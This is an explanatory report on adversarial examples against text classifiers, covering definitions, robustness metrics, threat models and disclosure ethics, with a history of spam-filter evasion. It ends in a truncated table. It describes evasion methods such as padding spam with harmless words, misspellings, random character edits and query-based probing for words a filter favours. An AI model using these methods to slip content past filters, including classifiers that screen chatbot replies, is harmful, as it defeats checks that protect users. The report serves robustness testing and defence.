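# Adversarial examples for text classifiers: testing and improving the robustness of deployed systems

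## What an adversarial text example is

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label hasn't changed. For example, a spammer might alter an email so that a spam filter delivers it, although a reader would still call it spam.

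Email providers use text classifiers to filter spam, and spammers who misspelled words to get past those filters produced the earliest adversarial text examples. Online platforms use classifiers to moderate comments and flag misinformation. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen replies before a customer reads them, for instance to block financial advice. In most of these uses, someone benefits when the classifier fails, and that person often writes the text.

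### From words to a decision

A classifier computes with numbers, so it first splits the text into units, called tokens, and converts them to numbers. A token may be a whole word, a single character or a word piece, which is a frequent fragment such as "ing". *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes the usual ways to do this conversion. The oldest method counts how often each word in the program's vocabulary occurs in the text and stores the counts in a list of numbers (a vector), with one position per word. One-hot encoding instead gives each token its own vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1. Most neural networks work with dense vectors, or embeddings, in which each word has a fairly short list of real numbers and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists.

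The remaining steps are easiest to follow in a small model. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) built several classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The simplest one averages the vectors of all the words in a review and passes the average through a small neural network, which produces one number, the logit. A standard function converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier chooses a label by comparing that score with a threshold, such as 0.5. Larger models such as BERT, which Google researchers pretrained on general text, do far more computation on the text, but they also produce scores and use them to choose a label.

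Two features of this arrangement help an opponent. First, the label changes abruptly at the threshold, so a small change in score can flip the label of a text that scores 0.51. Second, in an averaging model every replaced word shifts the average a little, so an opponent who chooses the replacements can make all the shifts go in the same direction. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. A spam filter that blocks mail at a lower score will catch more disguised spam, but it will also block more harmless messages (false positives).

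### The definition and its awkward condition

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a text, $y$ its correct label, and $A(x)$ the set of texts the opponent may turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. An adversarial example is a text $x'$ in $A(x)$ for which $f(x) = y$ but $f(x') \neq y$, even though $y$ is still the correct label for $x'$.

Every test needs to specify the set $A(x)$. *SAFER* (2020) defines it by giving each word a fixed list of synonyms that includes the word itself, and letting the opponent replace at most $R$ of the $L$ words in the sentence with entries from their lists. Such sets grow quickly. If each word of a ten-word sentence has five entries and the opponent may replace all ten, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, versions of the sentence.

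Some actual cases involve very small changes. Jia and colleagues report that their ordinary model labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example in which swapping two letters in "beautiful" reversed the label of a favourable review. Commercial products have had the same weakness. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows a ParallelDots sentiment service changing its answer from negative to positive when "Excellent" replaced "I".

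The last example is less clear-cut than the others because "excellent" is a word of praise and does not fit grammatically where "I" stood. Most readers would probably still take the comment as a complaint, but confirming that would require asking them. The definition requires that the correct label stay the same, a condition known as label preservation. Without it, anyone could "defeat" a sentiment classifier by rewriting "a good film" as "a bad film", even though the classifier should change its answer. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that covers both text and images, found that checks on the label ruled out many apparent successes.

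### Why text is harder to alter than an image

The term comes from image recognition, where Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to pixels could make a network misclassify a picture that looked the same to people. Each pixel is a number that can change by an amount too small to see, so a researcher can limit how much any pixel changes and assume, fairly safely, that the picture still shows the same thing.

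Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, since no word lies halfway between "found" and "discovered". An attacker could add a small quantity to a word's vector, but the resulting vector usually won't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to search over whole replacements. The gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the error fastest, can suggest promising candidates, but the attacker still has to insert a real word or character and check the classifier's output.

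Readers can also see every change to a text. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this raises a question about what should count as an adversarial example in text, because the original idea depended on changes nobody would notice. The usual test is whether people would still give the text the same label, even if they notice the edit. This test makes sense for a spammer, because a recipient who notices a typo may still understand the offer.

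Meaning is the greatest difficulty in defining an adversarial text example. Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting a negation word reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, because changing one word may preserve the meaning or reverse it.

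Computed word similarity helps only up to a point. Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to at most eight close neighbours, using vectors that other researchers had adjusted to keep opposites apart. If a classifier treated all neighbours, and neighbours of neighbours, as the same word, a single group would contain 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Each link in such a chain looks reasonable, but the words at the ends contradict each other. Jia and colleagues therefore defined the allowed replacements relative to the original text and did not let the search replace the same word twice.

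A classifier's vulnerability to misspellings also depends on how it splits text into tokens. Pruthi and colleagues found that models that process characters or word pieces were more vulnerable than a model that processes whole words, even though most of a misspelled word is still there. A whole-word model converts nearly every misspelling to the same "unknown word" token, so an attacker has few distinct inputs to try. Each misspelling is a different input to a character model, which gives the attacker more chances to find one that causes an error. On a task with only two possible answers, one well-chosen character edit per sentence lowered a word-piece BERT model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

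### Average error and worst-case error

Developers ordinarily test a classifier by running it on unaltered texts with known labels and measuring the share it labels correctly, called its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy estimates how the classifier will do on average, provided that future texts come from the same source as the test texts, but it gives little information about how the classifier will do on any particular text. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, observe that a model with a low average error may still do arbitrarily badly on a single input.

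When an opponent picks the input, the relevant quantity is the worst-case risk:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the source of the texts, and $\ell$ is the error, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. For each text, the formula takes the largest error over all allowed versions, so the text counts as an error if even one version gets a wrong answer. $R(f)$ is the expected value of this error over all texts. (Uesato and colleagues call this quantity "adversarial risk" and reserve "worst-case risk" for the largest error on any possible input.) Robust accuracy is $1 - R(f)$, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. The label $y$ stays fixed while the text varies, so the result makes sense only if the changes in $A(x)$ preserve the label.

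Suppose a classifier labels 95 out of 100 test texts correctly, and a search then finds adversarial examples for 60 of those 95. Clean accuracy is 95%. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled texts for which the search finds an adversarial example, is 60 out of 95, or about 63%. Robust accuracy is at most 35%, because only 35 of the 100 texts were labelled correctly and have so far survived the search.

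The two adversarial figures have different denominators, so quoting only one can easily mislead. The attack success rate excludes the five texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while robust accuracy includes them as failures. A second, worse classifier might label 70 texts correctly and lose 35 of them to the search. Its attack success rate would be 50%, which looks better than 63%, but it would also have only 35 texts still classified correctly.

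Real gaps can be wider than the one in the example. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network in the normal way to classify film reviews. Its accuracy was 89% on clean reviews and 7.9% when a search chose replacement words.

### Why random tests are no substitute

Altering texts at random measures how often a typical change causes an error, so it can miss the single change an opponent needs. The short sentence "you've seen them a million times", from Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, has 2,951 possible versions if up to three characters may change to a neighbouring key. If exactly one of them reverses the label, a tester who tries 100 versions at random has roughly a 3% chance of finding it, while an opponent who tries them all is certain to.

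Geometry also helps explain why a chosen change does more damage than a random one of the same size. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The smallest change that pushes the total across the threshold moves every input in proportion to its weight. A random change raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out. With $d$ inputs, a random change has to be larger than a chosen one by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, and the square root of 300 inputs is about 17. The result concerns continuous inputs and does not carry over exactly to words, but the cancelling does. Something similar happens with misspellings. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues,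 2020) found that typos in informative words did more damage than typos elsewhere, and random typos often fall on less informative words.

Training on random changes doesn't help much either. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data, which raised the convolutional network's accuracy under search from 7.9% to 35.2%. Using as many as 64 copies still did not make accuracy high. The median review has $10^{31}$ allowed versions, so the copies cover almost none of them. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also points out that random changes are easy to apply to characters and words but difficult to apply to whole sentences.

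### Why a failed search proves little

In the worked example, the search found no adversarial example for 35 of the texts. There may be none to find, or the search may have missed them. Uesato and colleagues point out that any search gives only a lower bound on the true risk, and therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. This means a better search can lower the 35% robust accuracy but not raise it.

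Huang and colleagues measured how much a search can miss. They used short sentences from film reviews, so they could check every allowed change, which for one sentence meant more than 1.4 million versions. Their search was HotFlip, which uses the gradient to select replacements. The figures below are the percentages of sentences that a character-based classifier labelled correctly with up to three typos allowed.

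| Training | Unaltered texts | After the HotFlip search | Every allowed change checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| With adversarial examples added | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |

The last row is troubling because accuracy fell to 25.8% under the full check. Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) had seemed to nearly solve the problem, since accuracy under search was only about four points below clean accuracy. One of the changes that HotFlip missed turned "seen" into "sern". The gap between the search and the full check was much smaller for classifiers that take whole words as input, where there were fewer changes to try, so the size of the error depends heavily on which changes the opponent is allowed to make.

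Comparisons between searches need care for the same reason. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports a case in which an existing method, BAE, cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 27.6%, and the paper's own method cut it to 5.8%. Testing with BAE alone would have overestimated the classifier's robustness under the looser rules. But the new method replaced just under twice as many words and left the text slightly less similar to the original, so part of the difference comes from allowing bigger changes, and some of the additional flips may come from texts whose correct label changed.

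Most of these figures come from small or older models labelling film reviews, and newer systems can behave differently. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that the classic small edits, such as swapping in synonyms or adding distracting sentences, barely affect Jev, a recent decision model. Other changes to the input could still affect it, and *DecisionRobust* found that resistance varied by task and type of attack.

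## How robustness analysis differs from an attack

A company testing its spam filter and a spammer trying to beat it can run the same search. Each starts with a message the filter blocks, tries changes to it, and keeps the ones that bring it closer to delivery. They can even use the same software. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* introduces an open-source Python library that generates adversarial examples for natural language processing (NLP) models and handles adversarial training. Whether a search counts as a test or an attack depends on the searcher's permission, access and goal, which changes suit them, and what they do with the result.

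### One search, two purposes

Security researchers use hat colours to describe whether a hacker has permission. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that a white hat hacker typically works for a company that wants its system secured, and a black hat hacker is a criminal. A gray hat hacker breaks into other people's systems without permission but hopes to make them safer. They argue that much research on attacking language software resembles gray hat work, because most researchers have no mandate from the organisations whose models they probe. The comparison fits better when researchers send thousands of altered messages through a live service than when they attack a downloaded copy of a classifier, which disturbs nobody. Testing a live service uses another organisation's system and may deliver some of the altered messages to real people.

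The company also has white-box access to its own filter, meaning that it can see the classifier's internals and compute gradients. An outsider usually has black-box access, which means submitting texts and seeing only the outputs. If the service returns a score, the outsider can learn that one misspelling lowered it from 0.97 to 0.91, and can build on that misspelling. If the service only blocks or delivers, the original and the misspelled text are both blocked, and the outsider doesn't learn that the misspelling helped.

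A spammer can stop searching once one version of a message gets through, but a tester needs many failures because a single one rarely shows what is wrong with the filter. Suppose a search gets 200 blocked messages past a filter, and 150 of them get through only with an added polite closing sentence. The tester can infer that the filter gives polite phrases too much weight and look for the cause in the training data. The tester also has to count the messages for which the search failed, since the estimate of robust accuracy depends on them.

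A tester decides in advance which changes to a text are allowed, so that different classifiers face the same test and the correct labels stay the same. A spammer cares only whether the message still sells the product, and can replace it with a new one. After the search, the spammer sends the message, while the tester retrains the classifier, or reports the weakness to someone who can, and then searches again to see whether the repair worked.

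### The parts of a threat model

A robustness figure is little use for judging risk until the tester specifies the opponent in a threat model, which sets out the opponent's goals, knowledge and resources, and the changes they may make. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives a detailed scheme for threat models in machine learning.

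An attacker may want a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). This distinction disappears when there are only two categories, but the direction of the error still matters. A spammer wants a filter to let spam through, while someone sabotaging a competitor's newsletter wants it to block harmless mail. A filter could resist one of these attacks but not the other.

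The opponent may know anything from the full model and its training data to only the classifier's answers to a limited number of queries (submitted texts). The opponent's budget covers those queries, computing time and labour.

The description of permitted changes must specify who chooses the starting text. The formula for worst-case risk in the previous section assumes that texts are drawn at random from a source, but a real spammer can choose which text to start from. Suppose a filter has 99% robust accuracy on spam, and a spammer has 1,000 advertisements that resemble the test messages. About ten of them can get through in some version, and the spammer needs only one. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message has a much harder task.

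Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the spammer or the developer moves first. If spammers have to choose a method before the developer trains the filter, the developer can collect examples of that method and train on them. If the developer trains the filter first, the filter has to handle whatever spammers invent afterwards. In email the game repeats, because both sides keep adapting.

### Why a tester may assume more access

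Testers often use white-box access even when no real opponent would have it. A failed search is little evidence that a system is robust, so testers want the strongest search available, and gradients can strengthen it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that the gradient identified the important positions well, and that trying more candidates at each step improved the attack only up to a point.

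A white-box attacker can ignore its extra knowledge and act like a black-box attacker, so a classifier that withstands every possible white-box attack within a set of changes also withstands every black-box attack within that set. Gilmer and colleagues use this reasoning to check published results for what they call hardness inversion, where a classifier is reported to do better against a white-box search than against a black-box one. In that case, the white-box search must have missed some attacks that work.

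Secrecy may also fail, such as when an insider copies the model. Gilmer and colleagues quote older advice that designers should assume as little as possible about what they can keep secret. According to the same advice, a test can be too pessimistic if it assumes an opponent who knows everything. If a social media site bans a user after one prohibited upload, a test that allows thousands of queries would overstate the danger from that user.

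White-box access suits a tester who is looking for weaknesses to repair. To estimate how likely a real attacker is to exploit them, the tester should repeat the search with the access and number of queries that attacker would have.

### The argument against tiny changes

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example more broadly than this report does, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even one written from scratch. They then distinguish five constraints on what an attacker can submit and look for a real case of each.

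| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can see | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards watch |
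| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They complained that well over fifty recent papers on defences had studied something close to the first row. In those papers the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may change it only within a small numerical limit. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product whose attackers needed their changes to be invisible. People who watch a pirated match will put up with visible cropping, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

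To show what the small limit leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the best defence then available for a standard collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break it with small pixel changes. Gilmer's team left the digit alone, so a person could still read it, but changed the background as much as they liked, and robust accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six queries and no access to the model's internals.

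An attacker may not need to change any inputs. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences reviewed in the paper lowered accuracy on unmodified inputs, which makes this attack easier. For example, a drop from 95% to 91% raises the number of errors from five to nine in every hundred inputs.

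Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers, $c$ the accuracy on other inputs and $r$ the accuracy on the attackers' inputs. Overall accuracy is then $(1-p)c + pr$. If an ordinary classifier has $c = 95\%$ and $r = 10\%$, and a hardened one has $c = 91\%$ and $r = 50\%$, the hardened one does better only when

$$p > \frac{95-91}{(95-91)+(50-10)} = \frac{4}{44} \approx 9\%.$$

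Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of this kind for three image classifiers. One hardened model did better than the ordinary one when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another hardened model was not the best choice at any value of $p$. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is wrong for email, where losing an important message does more harm than receiving an advertisement.

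Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He wrote that security usually depends less on the number of possible errors than on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, and whether many models share them. A classifier that makes few errors on ordinary inputs could still be easy to attack if those errors were predictable.

The paper accepts research on small changes for purposes other than security. Such changes can help in studying how well classifiers generalise to new data or how closely they imitate biological vision. They also make testing easier, because the altered images don't need to be relabelled. Goodfellow and others had hoped that solutions to this simplified problem would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 they had not.

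Most of this criticism concerns images, and Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt some earlier work on spam that studied tricks spammers really used. Text researchers could still make a similar mistake by searching only for subtle edits that no attacker needs.

### Does an attacker care if readers notice?

Researchers disagree about which changes to a text suit a practical attack and which are mainly useful for improving robustness. Zhang and colleagues (2019) argued that misspellings and broken grammar were poorly suited to practical attacks because people and grammar checkers would spot them. They accepted such examples only for making models more robust. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use crude edits and that subtle synonym replacement is mainly useful for testing and training.

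Chen and colleagues start from what someone posting abuse wants, which is to get past the detector and still insult the reader. The insult keeps its force even if the reader notices a stray space in a swear word. They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as the attacker's main goals, ahead of small changes and good grammar. They also object to searches that rely on the classifier's scores or gradients, since an abusive user may learn only whether the post appeared.

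ROCKET is a simple search designed to imitate such a user. It adds distracting words at the beginning or end of a text, then alters other words at random by inserting spaces or by inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters, until the classifier lets the text through. It was compared with published methods on ten datasets, using a BERT classifier, and every method had access only to the classifier's decisions. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of about 19 queries. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose replacement words, succeeded 56.8% of the time with about 139 queries, and human raters judged that its edits often destroyed the harmful meaning.

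Crude edits did not always work best. DeepWordBug, an older method that misspells words, had a success rate of 85.4% on the same tweets in its stronger setting. On satirical news, BERT-Attack succeeded 30.6% of the time and ROCKET only 4.4%, although BERT-Attack needed about 5,100 queries and ROCKET about 320. No method exceeded 6.5% on either email collection. The experiment supports Chen and colleagues' point that a method can look strong in a paper but be too slow for an ordinary user, though it covers only one model.

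Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, defend the older requirement and support it with a survey of 378 people. They argue that fake news and phishing messages must still persuade a person after getting past the filter, so odd wording makes them useless. Their example is a fake news story in which the alterations turned real names into absurd ones. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, replies to a similar argument about images that often nobody checks the inputs to systems built to run at scale.

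These positions conflict less once the tester specifies in the threat model who reads the text and what the attacker wants from that reader. Abuse can work even when visibly misspelled, but a phishing email that imitates a bank needs to look as though a bank wrote it. Chen and colleagues themselves concede that fluent spam and fake news get more of the response their senders want. A tester should therefore decide for each use how clumsy the attacker's text can be and still work, instead of applying one limit on visible changes to every classifier.

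### What real attackers appear to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies have given defences against adversarial examples low priority for this reason. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data, and a smaller group that the researchers studied closely used decades-old tricks.

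The classifier is also only one part of a working system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers try to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and the system does not respond instantly. A search that works against a classifier on a researcher's computer may therefore fail against the whole system or take much longer.

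The number of queries can be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money, and none of them counted human effort.

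This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An incident database contains only what people noticed and reported, and an attacker who used gradients successfully would have little reason to say so. The phishing sample consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about, so the sample would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

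More recent work is still divided on the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against programs that detect intruders on computer networks, because outsiders cannot see the model and have no easy way to query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This search works only if the attacker can make enough queries, which an email provider or a social network can limit.

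*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) concludes that many threats do not justify making a model robust, either because an attack is unlikely or because a measure outside the classifier works better. It also identifies cases in which a robust model is necessary. A bank or platform that follows this advice would compare retraining a classifier with other measures, such as limiting how many messages a new account can send.

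### What an unrealistic test can still show

A test may reveal a fault even if no attacker would run it. The film-review classifier that changed its answer when "discovered" replaced "found" was relying on something other than the reviewer's opinion, and it might make the same mistake when an honest reviewer wrote "discovered". Chen and colleagues accept this use of adversarial examples. They separate the security role from three others: testing how a model handles varied input, explaining its decisions and supplying training data. They think testers should have full access to the model for those three purposes. Raff and colleagues likewise see value in "lab" threat models for learning about a model's abilities and limits.

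It is less certain that repairing faults found this way protects against real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by training classifiers on unrealistic examples and attacking them with realistic ones. The question matters because realistic examples can take far longer to produce. For malware, one method took about 45 seconds to produce a working altered program, while a method that ignored whether the program would run took 0.002 seconds.

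Training on unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, effectively protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). It gave text classifiers only limited protection and malware detectors almost none, and adding more unrealistic examples did not make up the shortfall. The researchers found that these examples helped when they moved inputs in similar directions to realistic examples and about as far. A developer can therefore use an unrealistic test to find faults, but has to run a realistic one before claiming that a repair will stop attackers.

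Researchers also disagree about which text attacks are realistic. This study counted synonym replacement as the realistic attack and DeepWordBug's misspellings as the unrealistic one, whereas Chen and colleagues regard misspellings as what attackers really use. Its text results therefore show that training on misspellings gave limited protection against synonym replacement, but not how well training on synonym replacement would protect against misspellings.

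### Publishing tools and reporting weaknesses

A published search tool saves work for attackers as well as testers. The argument about effort strengthens this dual-use objection, because someone who could not write a search may be able to download one. Lent and colleagues compare the problem to that of remote-access software, which technicians use for repairs and criminals use to keep access to a network they have broken into.

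The argument for publication is that defenders need the help more than attackers do. Attackers have a strong incentive to turn a known weakness into a working attack, while defenders also have alerts to sort and systems to run. Published code also lets other researchers find mistakes in an experiment. This is one reason Apruzzese and colleagues ask for more of it, after finding that only half of the papers they reviewed released their code. Chen and colleagues drew ROCKET's rules partly from texts by real adversarial users, so publishing the rules gave attackers little that was new. Publishing a more efficient search for subtle replacements could help attackers more, if they had enough queries to run it.

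Publication is riskiest when it gives readers a working attack on a named service. Lent and colleagues report that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The usual remedy is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells the operator about the flaw first, often agrees a timetable for repairs, and publishes afterwards with advice on protection. Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 papers on language-model security and found that researchers had not widely adopted this practice.

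Notifying the operator first is harder when there is no single operator. Many companies may build classifiers on the same public model, and a weakness in that model affects all of them. Sometimes the company responsible no longer exists. Lent and colleagues point out that a researcher can then report the finding to a computer emergency response team, which handles security problems for a country or an industry, or share it only within a trusted group.

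A classifier's weakness may also outlast the timetable. A programmer can often correct a software bug by changing a few lines, but retraining a classifier on the reported examples may leave many others that still work, as in the typo experiment by Huang and colleagues. Waiting for a complete repair could mean never publishing. A researcher can instead describe the type of weakness and the size of the effect, but withhold the exact texts that get through. This protects users in the short term but makes the result harder to check. As a compromise, the researcher can give the full set of texts to the operator and to other researchers who agree not to circulate them.

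Researchers can make the choice separately for each part of a study. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, for instance, offers screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages, so defenders can see the tricks without visiting the pages. This is harder to do for text classifiers, because a readable copy of an evasive message is usually a working attack.

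## Email filters from 2004 to 2026

Email filters block spam and phishing mail, which is designed to trick people out of money or passwords. One of the oldest ways to get past them is to pad a message with harmless words. In 2004 and 2005, researchers measured how well this worked, and criminals were still using a version of it in 2026.

### How harmless words cancel suspicious ones

Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. A word that is more common in spam has a positive weight, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail has a negative one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the total as

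$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects the share of mail that is spam, and each later term is the weight of one word. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each category. The filter blocks messages that score above a threshold.

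Suppose that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and that a filter has learned these invented figures:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 8% | 1% | +2.08 |
| guaranteed | 5% | 0.5% | +2.30 |
| click | 20% | 10% | +0.69 |
| meeting | 1% | 4% | −1.39 |
| attached | 2% | 6% | −1.10 |

A message with the words "loan", "guaranteed" and "click" scores about 5.1, or odds of 160 to 1 that it is spam. (The example ignores the small contributions of absent words.) If the threshold is 3.0, or odds of about 20 to 1, the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds "meeting" and "attached" below the loan offer. The score falls to about 2.6, or odds of 13 to 1, and the filter delivers the message. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch this version, but the spammer could get past the filter again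 by adding a third harmless word.

Other linear filters have the same weakness. A maximum entropy filter (logistic regression) sets all its weights together to best predict the labels, instead of counting each word separately. But it still compares a sum with a threshold, so negative weights cancel positive ones.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter loses a little when it delivers spam and much more when it blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains when spam gets through, but each change reduces that gain because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. For each blocked message, the spammer looks for the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of a delivered message.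 In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words.

The filter's reply is to work out what the spammer would do. Let $m(x)$ be the message that the spammer would send in place of $x$. The filter then computes the probability of seeing a message $x'$, if it is spam, as

$$P(x' \mid \text{spam, disguised}) = \sum_{x\,:\,m(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

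The filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into $x'$. A spammer trying to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message gets through. Disguised spam therefore lies just below the spam threshold, and removing any one of the added words would push it back above. The filter uses this property to find the originals that a suspicious message could have come from.

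Dalvi and colleagues tested both players on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer could do | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
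|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the adversary-aware filter missed about as few as the ordinary filter had missed without an attack. The adversary-aware filter also blocked no legitimate messages under this attack, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer would seldom send undisguised spam, so a message that looks openly like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

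That reasoning makes the filter depend heavily on its assumptions about the spammer. The formula assigns zero probability of being spam to a spam message that the spammer could easily have disguised but sent unchanged, so the filter would deliver it. The experiments assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter's weights but didn't know that the filter had adapted. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic.

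Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. Once the spammer had used a set of harmless words heavily, those words became signs of spam, and the spammer dropped them. The words then regained their harmless weights and became useful to the spammer again, so the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The adversary-aware filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

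### Finding the right words without seeing the filter

A real spammer usually can't read a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek used much more realistic mail to study how many words such a spammer would need to get past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of that month. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

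Each attack was measured by the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers had already been using random words. Common English words worked, but most lists required more than 1,000 of them. The best method was to choose words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, which anyone can find by collecting spam and comparing word frequencies. With a well-chosen source of English, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. The spammer would have had to guess the source too, because news articles were the best source against one filter and the worst against the other.

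A spammer with an account on the service can do better by sending test messages and seeing which ones arrive. The spammer can't tell that a word helps if the filter still blocks the message, so Lowd and Meek first looked for a message that the filter only just blocks. They took a legitimate message and changed it into a spam message one word at a time, until the filter blocked it. The spammer then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight. A longer procedure also ranks these words by testing them against spam-like words, since a word that outweighs a strongly suspicious one must have a large negative weight.

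| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
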